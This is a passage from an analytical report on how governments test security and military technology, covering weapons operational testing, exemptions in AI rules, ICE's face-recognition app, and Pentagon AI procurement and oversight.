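The office, whose staff the defence secretary cut by about half in 2025, was overseeing 173 systems that September. According to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), as the office's yearly report is known from its initials, the director approved 87 test plans in the year. The verdicts were severe:

| Question | Fiscal 2025 | Previous nine years |
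|---|---|---|
| Could the weapon do its job in combat conditions? | 4 of 11 (36%) | 89 of 167 (53%) |
| Was it reliable, safe and usable enough? | 3 of 13 (23%) | 77 of 159 (48%) |
| Could it survive an enemy's attacks, including cyber-attacks? | 6 of 12 (50%) | 40 of 132 (30%) |

The table counts only full passes, so a weapon that was partly effective counts as a failure. The drop in 2025 may be chance, since four or fewer passes out of 11 would happen about one time in five even if nothing had changed. The nine-year record matters more, and in it nearly half of the weapons that the office could assess fell short of a full pass. That figure is public, whereas the TSA has never published anything similar about its machines.

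In fiscal 2025 the office judged the tests adequate for 16 of 26 systems, partly adequate for six and inadequate for four, about the same as in earlier years. In ten of its 28 evaluation reports it had too little data for a full assessment, because the systems were at an early stage of testing or fielding.

The published criticism can be specific. The Navy is buying the Next Generation Jammer, a pod that its Growler aircraft carry to disrupt enemy radar. According to FlightGlobal, the test office found that the pod performed at least as well as the old pod against the threats on the test range, but judged it "not suitable for supporting operational missions", mainly because it was unreliable. The office also reported that only one of three 2025 trials of a new missile for attacking air defences had succeeded. The Navy still plans to declare that missile ready for initial use before its main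 operational test.

### When testing was disputed or bypassed

In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia, and American crews fired Patriot missiles to stop them. In mid-February President George H. W. Bush told workers at the Patriot factory that the missiles had intercepted 41 of 42 Scuds. The Army later claimed success in about 80 per cent of engagements in Saudi Arabia and 50 per cent in Israel, and in 1992 lowered these figures to 70 and 40. GAO then checked the Army's evidence and found strong support for a destroyed warhead in only about 9 per cent of engagements. Theodore Postol and George Lewis, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied news footage and argued that Patriots had destroyed almost no warheads.

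Nobody can settle the number of hits, because hardly anyone collected the data. Portable recorders were available, but American commanders didn't use them because they feared the recorders would shut the system down. Crews and television viewers saw bright explosions near falling Scuds and took them for hits. Many of the Scuds were also breaking up on their own as they fell, which made the warheads harder to hit and was easy to mistake for a hit.

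The Patriot was built mainly to shoot down aircraft, and its designers had not expected crews to run it for days without a restart. A small timing error in its software grew the longer the system stayed on. Israeli users reported the problem on 11 February, and the Army sent out corrected software five days later, but it did not reach Dhahran in Saudi Arabia until 26 February. On 25 February a battery there, which had been running for about 100 hours, failed to track a Scud that hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers.

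The US defence against long-range missiles escaped the ordinary tests by design. In January 2002 defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld freed the new Missile Defense Agency from many of the Pentagon's usual purchasing rules. That December President George W. Bush ordered it to field a first version of the system by 2004, citing threats such as North Korea. Crews put interceptors into silos in Alaska in the summer of 2004. In the next two flight tests, in December 2004 and February 2005, the interceptor never left the ground. The legal barrier to full production didn't apply because the system was still officially in development.

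Rumsfeld's supporters argued that the country had no defence at all against such a missile, that an imperfect one might make an enemy hesitate, and that crews needed some equipment in place to test it. Congress also required the operational test office, DOT&E, to assess the programme every year, which it still does in a classified report. But the interceptors have hit their target in only a little over half of their tests since 1999, and those tests were scripted, unlike a real attack. Officials put the urgency of the threat ahead of testing when they bought the system, as with the puffer portals but on a far larger scale.

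Long-range missile defence is also the weapon that most resembles airport security. Nobody has ever fired a long-range missile at the United States, so the interceptors have never been tested in a real attack.

### War as a test

Some officers and defence companies argue that staged tests are a poor substitute for combat, and that an army learns faster by giving soldiers an early version and improving it. Their best evidence comes from Ukraine. The Excalibur is an American artillery shell guided by satellite signals. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Congress in 2024 that the shell hit its target about 70 per cent of the time when Ukrainians first used it, but only about 6 per cent six weeks later, after Russian forces had learned to jam the signals. The Washington Post reported that confidential Ukrainian assessments contained similarly low figures and that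 Ukraine's army had largely stopped using the shell.

When Russia jammed the rockets Ukraine fires from HIMARS launchers, American and Ukrainian specialists repeatedly changed the software. Drone pilots switched to models controlled through a fibre-optic cable, which jammers can't affect. In April 2024 William LaPlante, the Pentagon's head of purchasing, described a bomb that the United States had adapted for ground launch and sent to Ukraine after brief testing. It failed because of jamming, mud and other practical problems. He said that troops fighting for their lives will try a weapon that doesn't work about three times and then throw it aside.

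Even the Patriot now gets this kind of feedback. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that Ukraine's interception rate for ballistic missiles, which depends heavily on Patriots, had fallen from 37 per cent in August to 6 per cent in September, apparently because Russia had changed how its missiles fly in the last seconds. Ukrainian officials passed engagement data to the Americans so that they could adapt. These figures come from one side in a war, and neither they nor the Excalibur figures come from a controlled comparison, but Excalibur's fall from 70 to 6 per cent is too large to be a counting error.

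The argument for using war as a test is strong where an enemy adapts in weeks and a test plan takes years. DOT&E accepts part of it, and plans to use data from soldiers' early use of new systems in its own assessments. But testers could have jammed an Excalibur shell on a range, and DOT&E reports that it tests weapons against cyber-attack more often than against electronic warfare such as jamming. Learning in combat also exposes soldiers, and civilians near the target, to the harm from each failure. Users learn only what they can see, too: a Ukrainian gunner with a drone overhead knows within minutes where a shell landed, but a Patriot crew in 1991 saw only a flash in the sky, which didn't show whether the interceptor had worked.

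Counter-terrorism officers usually see even less evidence of whether a tool works, because attackers are rare and the ones they miss go unnoticed. As a result, nobody can tell the supplier when detection gets worse. The people using a bad tool also often lack the power to reject it. The Thai bomb squad that distrusted the GT200 had to use it anyway, whereas a Ukrainian gunner can switch to a different shell.

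### What explains the difference

Comparing the purchases makes it possible to separate the effect of the security label from other causes. In the second column, "staged" means testers can create a realistic case themselves.

| Purchase | How often can anyone observe a result? | Must it pass through a test before full purchase? | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drugs | Often | Yes, by law | Randomised trials |
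| Street cameras against crime | Often | No | About 80 evaluations, mostly after installation |
| School software | Often | No | Usually none |
| Major American weapons | Staged, and often in war | Yes, by law | Operational tests, which about half pass |
| Long-range missile defence | Staged only | Not in practice | Scripted interceptions |
| Airport scanners | Staged only | Only under the agency's own rules | Covert tests, mostly secret |
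| Air marshals | Almost never, and hard to stage | No | None |

Governments test major weapons more thoroughly than school software, even though weapons have the security label, secrecy and urgency, which school software lacks. So the label alone can't be enough to suppress testing. For the well-tested purchases at the top and middle of the table, the law requires testing before funds are released, and people can observe the results or produce them in a staged test. School software has observable results but no such law, and nobody checks the results.

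The comparison gives different answers on the four claims set out at the start. Security technology is evaluated less often than medicine, but not less often than ordinary civilian programmes, most of whose managers could not name a recent evaluation either. Security measures are evaluated less rigorously in one respect, since there are far fewer good studies of whether they reduce attacks than of whether cameras reduce crime. The rarity of attacks explains that gap better than the security label does. Rarity doesn't explain why nobody ran the feasible tests of behaviour detection or Quiet Skies, but Michigan's officials also skipped an easy test, and they had no security threat to cite.

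The claim about publicity has the best support. Defence managers were about half as likely as managers in general to say the public could easily access their results, the results of covert tests at airports stay classified, and Lum and colleagues could not look for secret evaluations. Secrecy directly explains this lack of public results, but the operational test office publishes verdicts on weapons every year, so some of the non-publication elsewhere is a choice.

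There is too little evidence to compare what happens after weapons and civilian programmes test poorly. The Pentagon often keeps buying weapons after a poor report, but nobody has tracked how long schools keep software that fails. Urgency is the weakest explanation for differences in testing. It led officials to field missile defence early, but regulators facing a pandemic still required a trial and got an answer within months.

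None of these comparisons fully isolates the effect of the security label, because the purchases differ in so many other ways. A better comparison would hold constant the device and the rarity of what it detects. For example, steel mills and scrapyards run radiation monitors much like the ones at ports, to keep lost radioactive material out of the furnace. If mill owners test their monitors more carefully than customs agencies do, the security label could well be the reason, but nobody seems to have made that comparison.

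## Which AI rules exempt security uses, and what happens where the rules apply?

New drugs and major weapons are among the best-tested things governments buy, largely because laws require the tests. Since 2024, governments have written similar requirements for AI, but the main ones exempt military and national-security uses.

| Rule | What it leaves out | Duty that an exempt use escapes | Position at the end of 2026 |
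|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 2(3) | Systems used only for military, defence or national-security purposes | Testing and a formal check before sale of "high-risk" systems, and a fundamental-rights assessment by public bodies that use them | Bans on some uses apply, but the high-risk duties don't start until December 2027 for most such systems |
| Council of Europe convention on AI, Article 3 | National defence, and national security if a country so chooses | Risk and impact assessment, with testing before first use "where appropriate" | Binds only countries that ratify it, and only after five ratifications |
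| US budget office memo M-25-21 | AI that is part of a "national security system" | Testing before deployment, an impact assessment, monitoring and appeals for "high-impact" AI | In force, with a compliance deadline of 3 April 2026 |
| UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard | Details that departments withhold on national-security grounds | Publishing a record of the tool, including how the department tested it | In force as government policy, not as statute |

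The EU exemption covers systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether the user is an intelligence agency or a private contractor. Recital 24, in the Act's explanatory preamble, deals with mixed cases. If a company sells one system to both an army and a police force, the Act applies to it. If police borrow a system built for the army, even temporarily, they have to make sure it complies. But an intelligence service may buy an ordinary police system and use it outside the Act.

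The exemption currently removes less than critics sometimes suggest, because the high-risk duties have not started. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Parliament and the member states agreed that year to postpone them. Until they start, the exemption mainly frees intelligence agencies from the bans, such as the one on police scanning crowds with live face recognition outside a few listed situations. Statewatch's *Automating Authority* adds that the EU's own large policing and migration databases are exempt until 2030.

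In the United States, the exemption depends on what a system does, not on which agency owns it. It covers national security systems, which handle intelligence, code-breaking, the command of forces or weapons, or classified information. The Pentagon's payroll software therefore falls under M-25-21, as does most of what immigration officers use. Exempt systems may still be subject to other rules. In 2024 the White House's *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* gave national security systems separate direction. FEDagent's *President Trump Orders National Security Agencies to Accelerate AI Adoption* reported that a June 2026 memorandum ordering faster adoption revoked parts of that policy.

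The British standard contains no duty to test anything. A department that invokes national security escapes only the duty to publish.

### The case for the exemptions

European governments wanted the exemption mainly because the EU's treaties leave national security to each member state, and they did not want an EU law to reach into it. For weapons, recital 24 adds that international law is a better framework for regulating lethal force. Governments also argue that a public record of how an intelligence tool works and where it fails would help the people it is meant to find.

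Secrecy doesn't rule out a duty to test, though, because an inspector with a security clearance could check that the test took place.

The constitutional argument is stronger, though lawyers dispute how far it goes. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2020 that the national-security exception protects only what the state does itself, so EU law applies to phone companies that a government orders to keep data for its spies. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) argues that Article 2(3) conflicts with this ruling by exempting private firms too, and that the court may one day narrow it. But the court was interpreting older laws on electronic communications. Lawmakers can usually choose to leave something out of a new law, and the court might well accept that choice.

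Some legal duties apply even to exempt systems. An agency that gets personal data from private companies may still have to follow EU data protection law, according to Verfassungsblog. The European Convention on Human Rights also has no general exclusion for national security, so someone harmed by an exempt system could still sue. However, courts can usually provide a remedy only after the harm has happened.

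Critics worry most that officials will apply the national-security label too broadly. *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability* (Prabu and Wisniak, 2026) gives two examples from outside the security services. Spain has used software since 2017 to decide who gets help with electricity bills. When a campaign group asked to see the code, the government refused, partly on national-security grounds. In 2025, seven years after the request, the Supreme Court ordered the government to release it. Serbia's government also cited national security when it refused to show the country's equality commissioner an algorithm that helps decide welfare payments. Neither case involved the AI Act, and Serbia isn't in the EU, but both show that officials will invoke national security to withhold benefits software. The Spanish case also shows that a court can overrule them.

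### Police work or national security?

Disputes will probably be hardest to resolve over systems that both police and intelligence agencies use. The Court of Justice distinguishes threats to national security, which must be serious and present or foreseeable, from the general and permanent risk of crime and disorder, and terrorism can fall into either category. A supplier has to know which rules apply before it sells a system, but nobody can predict then what threats the customer will face later.

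A Verfassungsblog post predicts that suppliers who serve both markets will build two versions, one that complies with the Act and one that doesn't. Recital 24 also lets them sell the compliant version to everyone, which is cheaper. If they do, the exemption will matter mainly for systems that an agency builds itself or orders specially.

Police covered by the Act also have lighter duties than other users. Statewatch describes widespread secrecy over the testing of police and border AI, and a procedure that lets suppliers decide for themselves that a system isn't really high-risk. It also obtained a document in which a little-known group of senior police officers took credit for "important changes" to the governments' negotiating position, including on exceptions for law enforcement.

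Enforcement may be a bigger problem than any of these gaps. Hungary banned Pride events and used face recognition on people who took part in protests. Prabu and Wisniak think this may directly breach the Act's ban on live face recognition, which took effect in February 2025. They wrote a year later that Hungary had not claimed the national-security exemption and that campaigners were still urging the European Commission to act.

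### A face-recognition app on the street

The best-documented example of a security tool that no exemption covers is Mobile Fortify, a phone app used by officers of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people from inside the United States. An officer photographs a face or fingerprints, and the app sends the images to computers run by the border agency, Customs and Border Protection (CBP). The computers return possible matches with names and other details. Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC* identifies the Japanese company NEC as the supplier of the matching software.

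ICE began using the app on 20 May 2025, according to DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory*, the department's public list of its AI systems. The inventory lists the app's purpose as confirming people's identities in the field, where officers have limited information and would otherwise have to search several systems.

Privacy officers at ICE and CBP had reviewed the app about a week earlier. They agreed that it needed a privacy impact assessment, a published study of the risks to people whose data a system collects, but decided that existing documents were sufficient. In November 2025 the Electronic Privacy Information Center and 24 other groups objected in a letter to the department (EPIC (2025)). They noted that one of those documents covered people ICE was investigating or trying to deport, whereas officers can scan anyone they meet. The system also keeps photographs for 15 years, including those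 of American citizens.

In January 2026 the inventory listed the app as deployed and high-impact, meaning its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. ICE marked the AI impact assessment as in progress, along with testing before deployment, independent review, monitoring, a fail-safe and a way for people to appeal. By then officers had been using the app for eight months. ICE said it had not tested the matching models, because they belong to CBP. None of this yet broke M-25-21, which gave agencies until April to comply.

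The unfinished testing matters because identifying a stranger is much harder than confirming who someone is. At a passport gate, software compares a traveller's face with one photograph, usually in good light. On the street, an officer may have no name to check, so the software has to search a database. Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) reported that the department's databases hold more than 1.2 billion face images. If the software wrongly matched two different people once in a million comparisons, a search through all the images would produce about 1,200 false matches. To bring that down to about one, the error rate would have to be one in a billion.

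Engineers can get closer to that by requiring a stricter match, but the software will then miss more people whose photographs are dark, blurred or taken from the side. Searching fewer images also helps. A letter published by Senator Markey's office names two CBP databases that the app appears to use, so it may not search everything.

EPIC and its co-signatories made the same complaint about photographs taken in the field, and said studies had found higher error rates for women and people of colour. 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* describes testimony by a CBP official that the app returned two different wrong names for one detained woman. One case can't establish an error rate, and the inventory doesn't give one. The department could measure the rate in a few days by photographing volunteers whose names it knows, at night and at awkward angles, and counting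 the mistakes. This would be easier than testing behaviour detection, which requires people to imitate terrorists.

How officers treat a match matters as much as the error rate. ICE has said the app's result is a "definitive" determination of a person's immigration status, according to 404 Media. CBP and the TSA check identity documents when there is a problem with a match. A 2023 department directive barred officers from using face recognition as the sole basis for enforcement, and EPIC asked the department whether that directive was still in force.

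The department has answered that the app is lawful, sets a high threshold for a match and searches only limited CBP data. It also says in the inventory that the app makes identification faster, which might spare a citizen without papers several hours in detention if the match is correct. But the threshold may not be high enough for street photographs, and a test would show whether it is.

### After the April deadline

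Under M-25-21, agencies had to stop using any high-impact AI that lacked the minimum safeguards by 3 April 2026. For its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended every use that fell short. The Department of Veterans Affairs completed the safeguards for its 90 deployed high-impact uses and pulled back four others. The Department of Homeland Security, then more than 50 days into a partial government shutdown, had published no update.

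ICE kept using Mobile Fortify. In June, *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces to Verify Immigration Status* (Cox, 2026) reported that officers were scanning people's faces on American streets, and that ICE planned to give a second face-recognition app to potentially more than a thousand local police agencies. Two weeks later, *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (Anderson, 2026) reported that some agencies already had it.

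FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security updated its inventory in July and had generally filled in the safeguards for its high-impact uses. That is progress, but an inventory entry shows only that an agency says it ran a test, not how many people the software misidentified. GAO had already found that the January version contained the required information, but EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) notes that it gave little detail about how well the enforcement tools perform.

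The July update also shows how an agency can avoid the rules without an exemption. CBP removed the high-impact label from an identity app for travellers without giving a reason, and deleted the safeguards it had listed. ICE reclassified its licence-plate reader as a pilot, although the tool had been in operation since September 2025. Small, short pilots don't need the full safeguards. The department had already used its power to downgrade many systems. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reported 51 high-impact uses in January and another 46 that the rules presume to be high-impact but that officials had decided were not.

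Officials usually justified a downgrade by saying that the software only supports a human decision. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, calls this defence a fallacy. The defence is reasonable for a tool that tidies address lists, but much less so when an officer has no other information about the person in front of him.

The rules did have some effect. In July ICE retired Hurricane Score, software that since 2019 had rated how likely immigrants were to abscond while their cases were pending. Mackler (2026), in *Immigration as a Test Case for Executive AI Governance*, explains that one of its faults was to take account of how closely ICE was already monitoring a person. Strict supervision therefore raised the score, which could justify stricter supervision. ICE did not say whether it dropped the tool because of this fault.

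In September 2026 the Department of Homeland Security replaced its AI directive. The new version still bans using AI for improper large-scale surveillance, but lets the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement, including the bans (Wilkinson, 2026, *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*). ICE said of one surveillance contract that it would check any use of AI by the contractor against the directive. But Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected that waivers need no independent review, have no expiry date and need not be disclosed. Waivers must be consistent with government-wide policy, so the officer can't simply cancel M-25-21. That policy requires agencies to publish waivers of its safeguards with reasons (National Law Review), but the department's own bans don't have that protection.

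### Does exemption or weak enforcement matter more?

For tools that police and border officers use on the public, weak enforcement matters more than exemptions. The rules covered Mobile Fortify, and the Department of Homeland Security had put it in the strictest category, yet officers used it for at least eight months before ICE had finished the basic checks. The department decides which of its systems are high-impact, whether its tests are good enough and when to grant a waiver. Its inspector general found that it had not done enough to show that its AI complies with the rules, according to Mackler. Congress withheld the money for full production of new radiation portals because it wanted proof that they worked, but no money depends on an entry in the AI inventory.

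The security label only partly explains weak self-policing, which seems to be common across the government. The departments of Transportation, Commerce, and Health and Human Services had not published updates after the April deadline either, and the Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency downgraded some of their own high-impact systems. Weak self-policing can matter more in immigration enforcement, where an error in an officer's app can put someone in detention.

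The exemption probably matters more for military and intelligence systems, because it removes the public record as well as the duty to test. M-25-21 required the department to disclose that ICE had not finished testing Mobile Fortify, which is how people learned of it. Even that record has gaps. According to Mackler, documents released through a lawsuit show that ICE had about 42 AI tools in May 2024, when the public inventory listed 23. Outsiders usually can't tell whether anyone tested an exempt system. Ending the exemptions would give them a record to check, but if agencies still policed themselves, many of the new entries would probably also read "in progress".

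## How are military and intelligence AI systems bought and tested now?

The pre-deployment testing requirement that covered ICE's face-recognition app does not apply to AI in weapons or intelligence systems. The American rules for those systems are mostly orders from the president and the defence secretary, which have put speed first since January 2026. The orders still call for testing, but they let officials waive much of it.

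### The January strategy

On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, sent senior commanders an AI strategy. It commits the Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Defense Department, to becoming an "AI-first" fighting force. One of its seven flagship projects gives commercial AI models to the department's three million staff. Another builds AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Each project had six months to produce a first demonstration by its intended users.

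The strategy requires the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which runs AI policy for the department, to get new models to users within 30 days of public release. In that time, testers can run a set of prepared questions through a model, but they can hardly watch typical users work with it in realistic conditions. If eight suppliers each released three models a year, testers would have a new one to evaluate about every two weeks, and it might behave differently from the last.

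Hegseth also told officials to "eliminate blockers" to data sharing, security approvals, testing, contracting and hiring. The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which places testing among the obstacles, although the order could literally mean removing whatever holds up testing. According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said in a speech that the department now treats such barriers as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

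A new Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't in statute. It can't waive the law that requires major weapons to undergo an operational test before full production. But most AI software is not a major weapon programme, and the rules for testing it are largely department policy, which the board can waive. The strategy sets no time limit on waivers and doesn't require them to be published.

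Officials will decide which AI projects to keep funding mainly by how much people use a system and how much it affects the mission. Usage is easier to measure, but like the TSA's count of passengers checked against watch lists, it doesn't show whether a system works. Soldiers can use a bad tool often, as they did the GT200. Mission impact could approximate effectiveness if analysts compared units with and without the system, but the strategy gives no method for measuring it.

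Officials had fielded unproven technology out of urgency before, as with the puffer portals and missile defence, but those were decisions about single purchases. Hegseth made the practice a general, openly announced policy with no end date, because he expects military AI to be a race "for the foreseeable future".

### The presidential memorandum

On 5 June, President Trump set AI policy for both the armed forces and the intelligence agencies in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026). The memorandum replaced a Biden-era one. *Speed Over Caution* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) described the change as a shift from "cautious governance first" to "speed of adoption first".

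Under adoption, one of NSPM-11's four pillars, agencies must give staff the most advanced models "without delay". Under adaptation, they should generally adapt commercial or open-source products before building their own. The accountability pillar forbids unlawful surveillance, censorship and ideological bias, and holds commanders and agency heads responsible for compliance.

The assurance pillar requires agencies to make sure that their AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and to carry out "testing, evaluation, validation, and verification". This duty covers the secret systems that M-25-21 leaves out, so it goes further than critics of the memorandum sometimes acknowledge. It is weaker than the weapons law, though, because nobody outside the agency has to judge the results and no funding depends on them.

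Tests must assure confidentiality, integrity, reliability, availability and interoperability, most of which are computer-security properties. Reliability, which NSPM-11 defines as performing "as required, without failure, under given conditions", comes closest to effectiveness. But a system can meet its requirements every time and still achieve nothing if the requirements were wrong. The puffer portals, for example, might have met a specification for sampling air and still missed a well-wrapped bomb.

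Assurance also covers suppliers. Contracts must prevent any company from disabling or changing a system without the government's approval. The rule is sensible because a commander could otherwise lose access to software in the middle of an operation, but it doesn't ensure that the software works well.

Officials had until early September to update the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons and to write a policy for AI in national security systems, which should match M-25-21 as far as appropriate. They had until early October to submit standard methods for testing national-security AI, which are to be published only "where appropriate". The memorandum also proposes an AI test range, if money is available. A strict policy and good test methods would close much of the gap that the exemption left, even if outsiders could not see the results. EPIC, the privacy group that objected to ICE's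 app, wrote in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that NSPM-11 "pays lip service" to constitutional rights.

### From one model to eight companies

In early 2026, press accounts described Anthropic's Claude as the only advanced commercial model in use on the Pentagon's classified networks. Anthropic did not allow the military to use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that fire without human control. The Pentagon's January strategy required models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" and "any lawful use" wording in every AI contract within 180 days. Neither side gave way, and the department labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. In October the company asked a federal appeals court to rehear its challenge to the label, according to the news site behind Bot Mutiny's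 *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026).

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements to put other companies' AI on its classified networks. It first listed Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, SpaceX, Nvidia and Reflection, then added Oracle later that day (Breaking Defense, 2026). Martin (2026) wrote in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* that ChatGPT and other systems would replace Claude. Several of the eight firms mainly supply computing infrastructure rather than competing models.

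Having several suppliers could improve testing, because an evaluator can give each model the same images or reports and rank the results, as Stewart and Mueller ranked cockpit barriers above air marshals. Having several suppliers also reduces what NSPM-11 calls "dangerous dependencies on single vendors". But a dispute over contract terms, not Claude's performance, pushed out the incumbent.

Buyers were poorly prepared to write tests into their contracts. In January 2026 GAO reported that officials at four agencies were not ready to share lessons from buying AI, for example on testing requirements, because their policies did not require them to collect any. The four were the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security, and Veterans Affairs, and the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government. Since two of these are not security agencies, the failing has little to do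 with security. Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes* lists "early testing and continuous evaluation" among the six main problems GAO found. In 2023 GAO urged the Pentagon to issue department-wide guidance on buying AI, and in May 2025 officials were still reviewing a draft.

### Ten uses out of 378

The Pentagon has a programme called Responsible AI for making AI safe and trustworthy. It is based on ethical principles the department adopted in 2020, six broad tenets from 2021, and a 2022 plan with 64 tasks. Congress asked GAO to examine how well the programme was working, and GAO published the results in October 2026 as *Artificial Intelligence*.

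CDAO officials told GAO that the department had reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) adds that the officials thought the true number was probably higher. GAO surveyed ten parts of the department, including the five armed services, Special Operations Command and two intelligence agencies, about one use each. The uses included AI agents and software that recognises targets.

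| What GAO asked about | Answers for the ten uses |
|---|---|
| Did any requirements for the system match the Responsible AI tenets? | Four said none did |
| Would someone continuously monitor its outputs after deployment? | Seven said yes, three didn't know |
| Had the office identified operational risks? | Six had, four had not |
| Did guidance set up a body to oversee it? | Nine had done this or begun to |
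| Did guidance set up oversight activities? | Seven had taken steps |

More of the offices had created committees than had identified risks. This fits the earlier finding that overseers check what they can see, since a signed order is enough to create a committee on paper. GAO's questions had the same limit, because they covered whether offices planned to monitor their systems but not how often the target-recognition software was right.

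GAO chose ten components and one AI use from each, and warned that these ten uses can't represent all 378. "Four out of ten" therefore doesn't mean 40 per cent of the department's AI, but it does show that some systems had no requirements matching the tenets years after the department adopted them.

The office meant to help was understaffed. A 2023 memo authorised ten posts for the Responsible AI division, including one for an ethicist, but only three were filled in February 2026. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) led with this shortage. CDAO officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the remaining posts while the office was restructuring. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the 2022 plan were unfinished.

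The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. Four components told GAO that during the gap they had run into problems they could have solved better together. Marine Corps officials said that the Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems. Air Force officials said that suppliers would not reveal enough about the data and algorithms in their models, which is the buyer's difficulty that Akerlof described. GAO recommended that the council get a charter and that CDAO address the staff shortage, and the department agreed to both.

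The January 2026 strategy can't have caused the gaps in the survey or the council's lapse. GAO collected the survey answers between June and August 2025, and the council stopped meeting in late 2024. The administration that issued the strategy had, however, been in office since January 2025. The department let work on its own ethical rules slip before the strategy, which looks more like the delays at civilian agencies that missed the April deadline than like a response to an emergency.

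### Fewer people to test weapons

When AI is part of a major weapon, the operational test office, DOT&E, has to judge whether the weapon works. On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to drop every function the law did not require and to cut its staff. He said an internal review had found redundant work that slowed the delivery of weapons, and he expected the change to save $300 million a year, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

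The table gives authorised civilian posts from GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a June 2026 review of the reorganisation.

| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
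| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Breaking Defense and Military Times (2026) give a higher starting figure of 126 authorised posts before the cut, 106 of them filled. The later figures of 30 and 45 are the same in all these sources. The office has kept about half its posts by GAO's table and a little over a third by the press count. The difference may be because GAO's table leaves out units that the reorganisation abolished. Military Times names two of these units, one of which handled emerging technologies and so presumably AI.

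The number of programmes on the office's oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 for four years. Not all of the drop is lost scrutiny, because some programmes had finished testing, merged or been cancelled. The office removed others because it decided they no longer needed oversight.

The remaining staff told GAO that they had more programmes to cover, some of them in fields they did not know, and named electronic warfare as a gap. That gap matters because Russian jamming made the Excalibur shell nearly useless. A halt on a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months. According to GAO, staff thought the cuts made it more likely that troops would receive weapons with "undocumented operational shortfalls". GAO did not identify any fielded weapon that had failed because of the cuts, but such a failure would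 be hard to find so soon because the people who would have documented it have left.

Fast-track purchases are the larger gap in test oversight for AI. The Pentagon can buy prototypes and quickly produced systems through a route called the middle tier of acquisition, which skips many of the usual steps. In February 2026 the test office oversaw 15 of roughly 110 active efforts on this route, even though Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them. The law does not explicitly give the office authority over these efforts. Staff told GAO that the armed services might use the route to avoid operational tests.

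On paper, the weapons law is still the clearest counterexample to the idea that the security label suppresses testing. But its protection depends on an office with enough staff and on purchases staying within the categories the law covers, and both conditions have weakened.

### What anyone has measured

Project Maven, started in 2017, is the Pentagon's best-known AI system. It finds and labels objects in images and video so that analysts can go straight to the vehicles or buildings that matter. Its accuracy would be easy to test, because testers can park tanks in a field and fly over them in different weather. The TSA lacks some data because attacks are rare, but testing Maven doesn't depend on waiting for attacks.

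Few performance figures are public. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that soldiers in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 per cent of the time and less than 30 per cent in snow. These figures came from an officer who ran the work, not from a published test. They also leave out false positives, which matter because most of what a drone films is not a tank. Nobody seems to have published a later figure that would show whether Maven has improved, though its developers certainly have better models available now.

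An average can also hide the conditions in which a system fails. In 2021 an Air Force general, Daniel Simpson, described an experimental target-recognition program that had done well in training but was only about 25 per cent accurate when the sensor's viewpoint changed. Its reported confidence was still 90 per cent, so a user who saw only that figure would have had no warning of the failure.

The evidence on speed is better. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported in 2024 that about 20 people using Maven could do the targeting work that had occupied some 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That is a large gain in operational utility, but it doesn't establish whether the 20 people chose targets as well as the 2,000 did.

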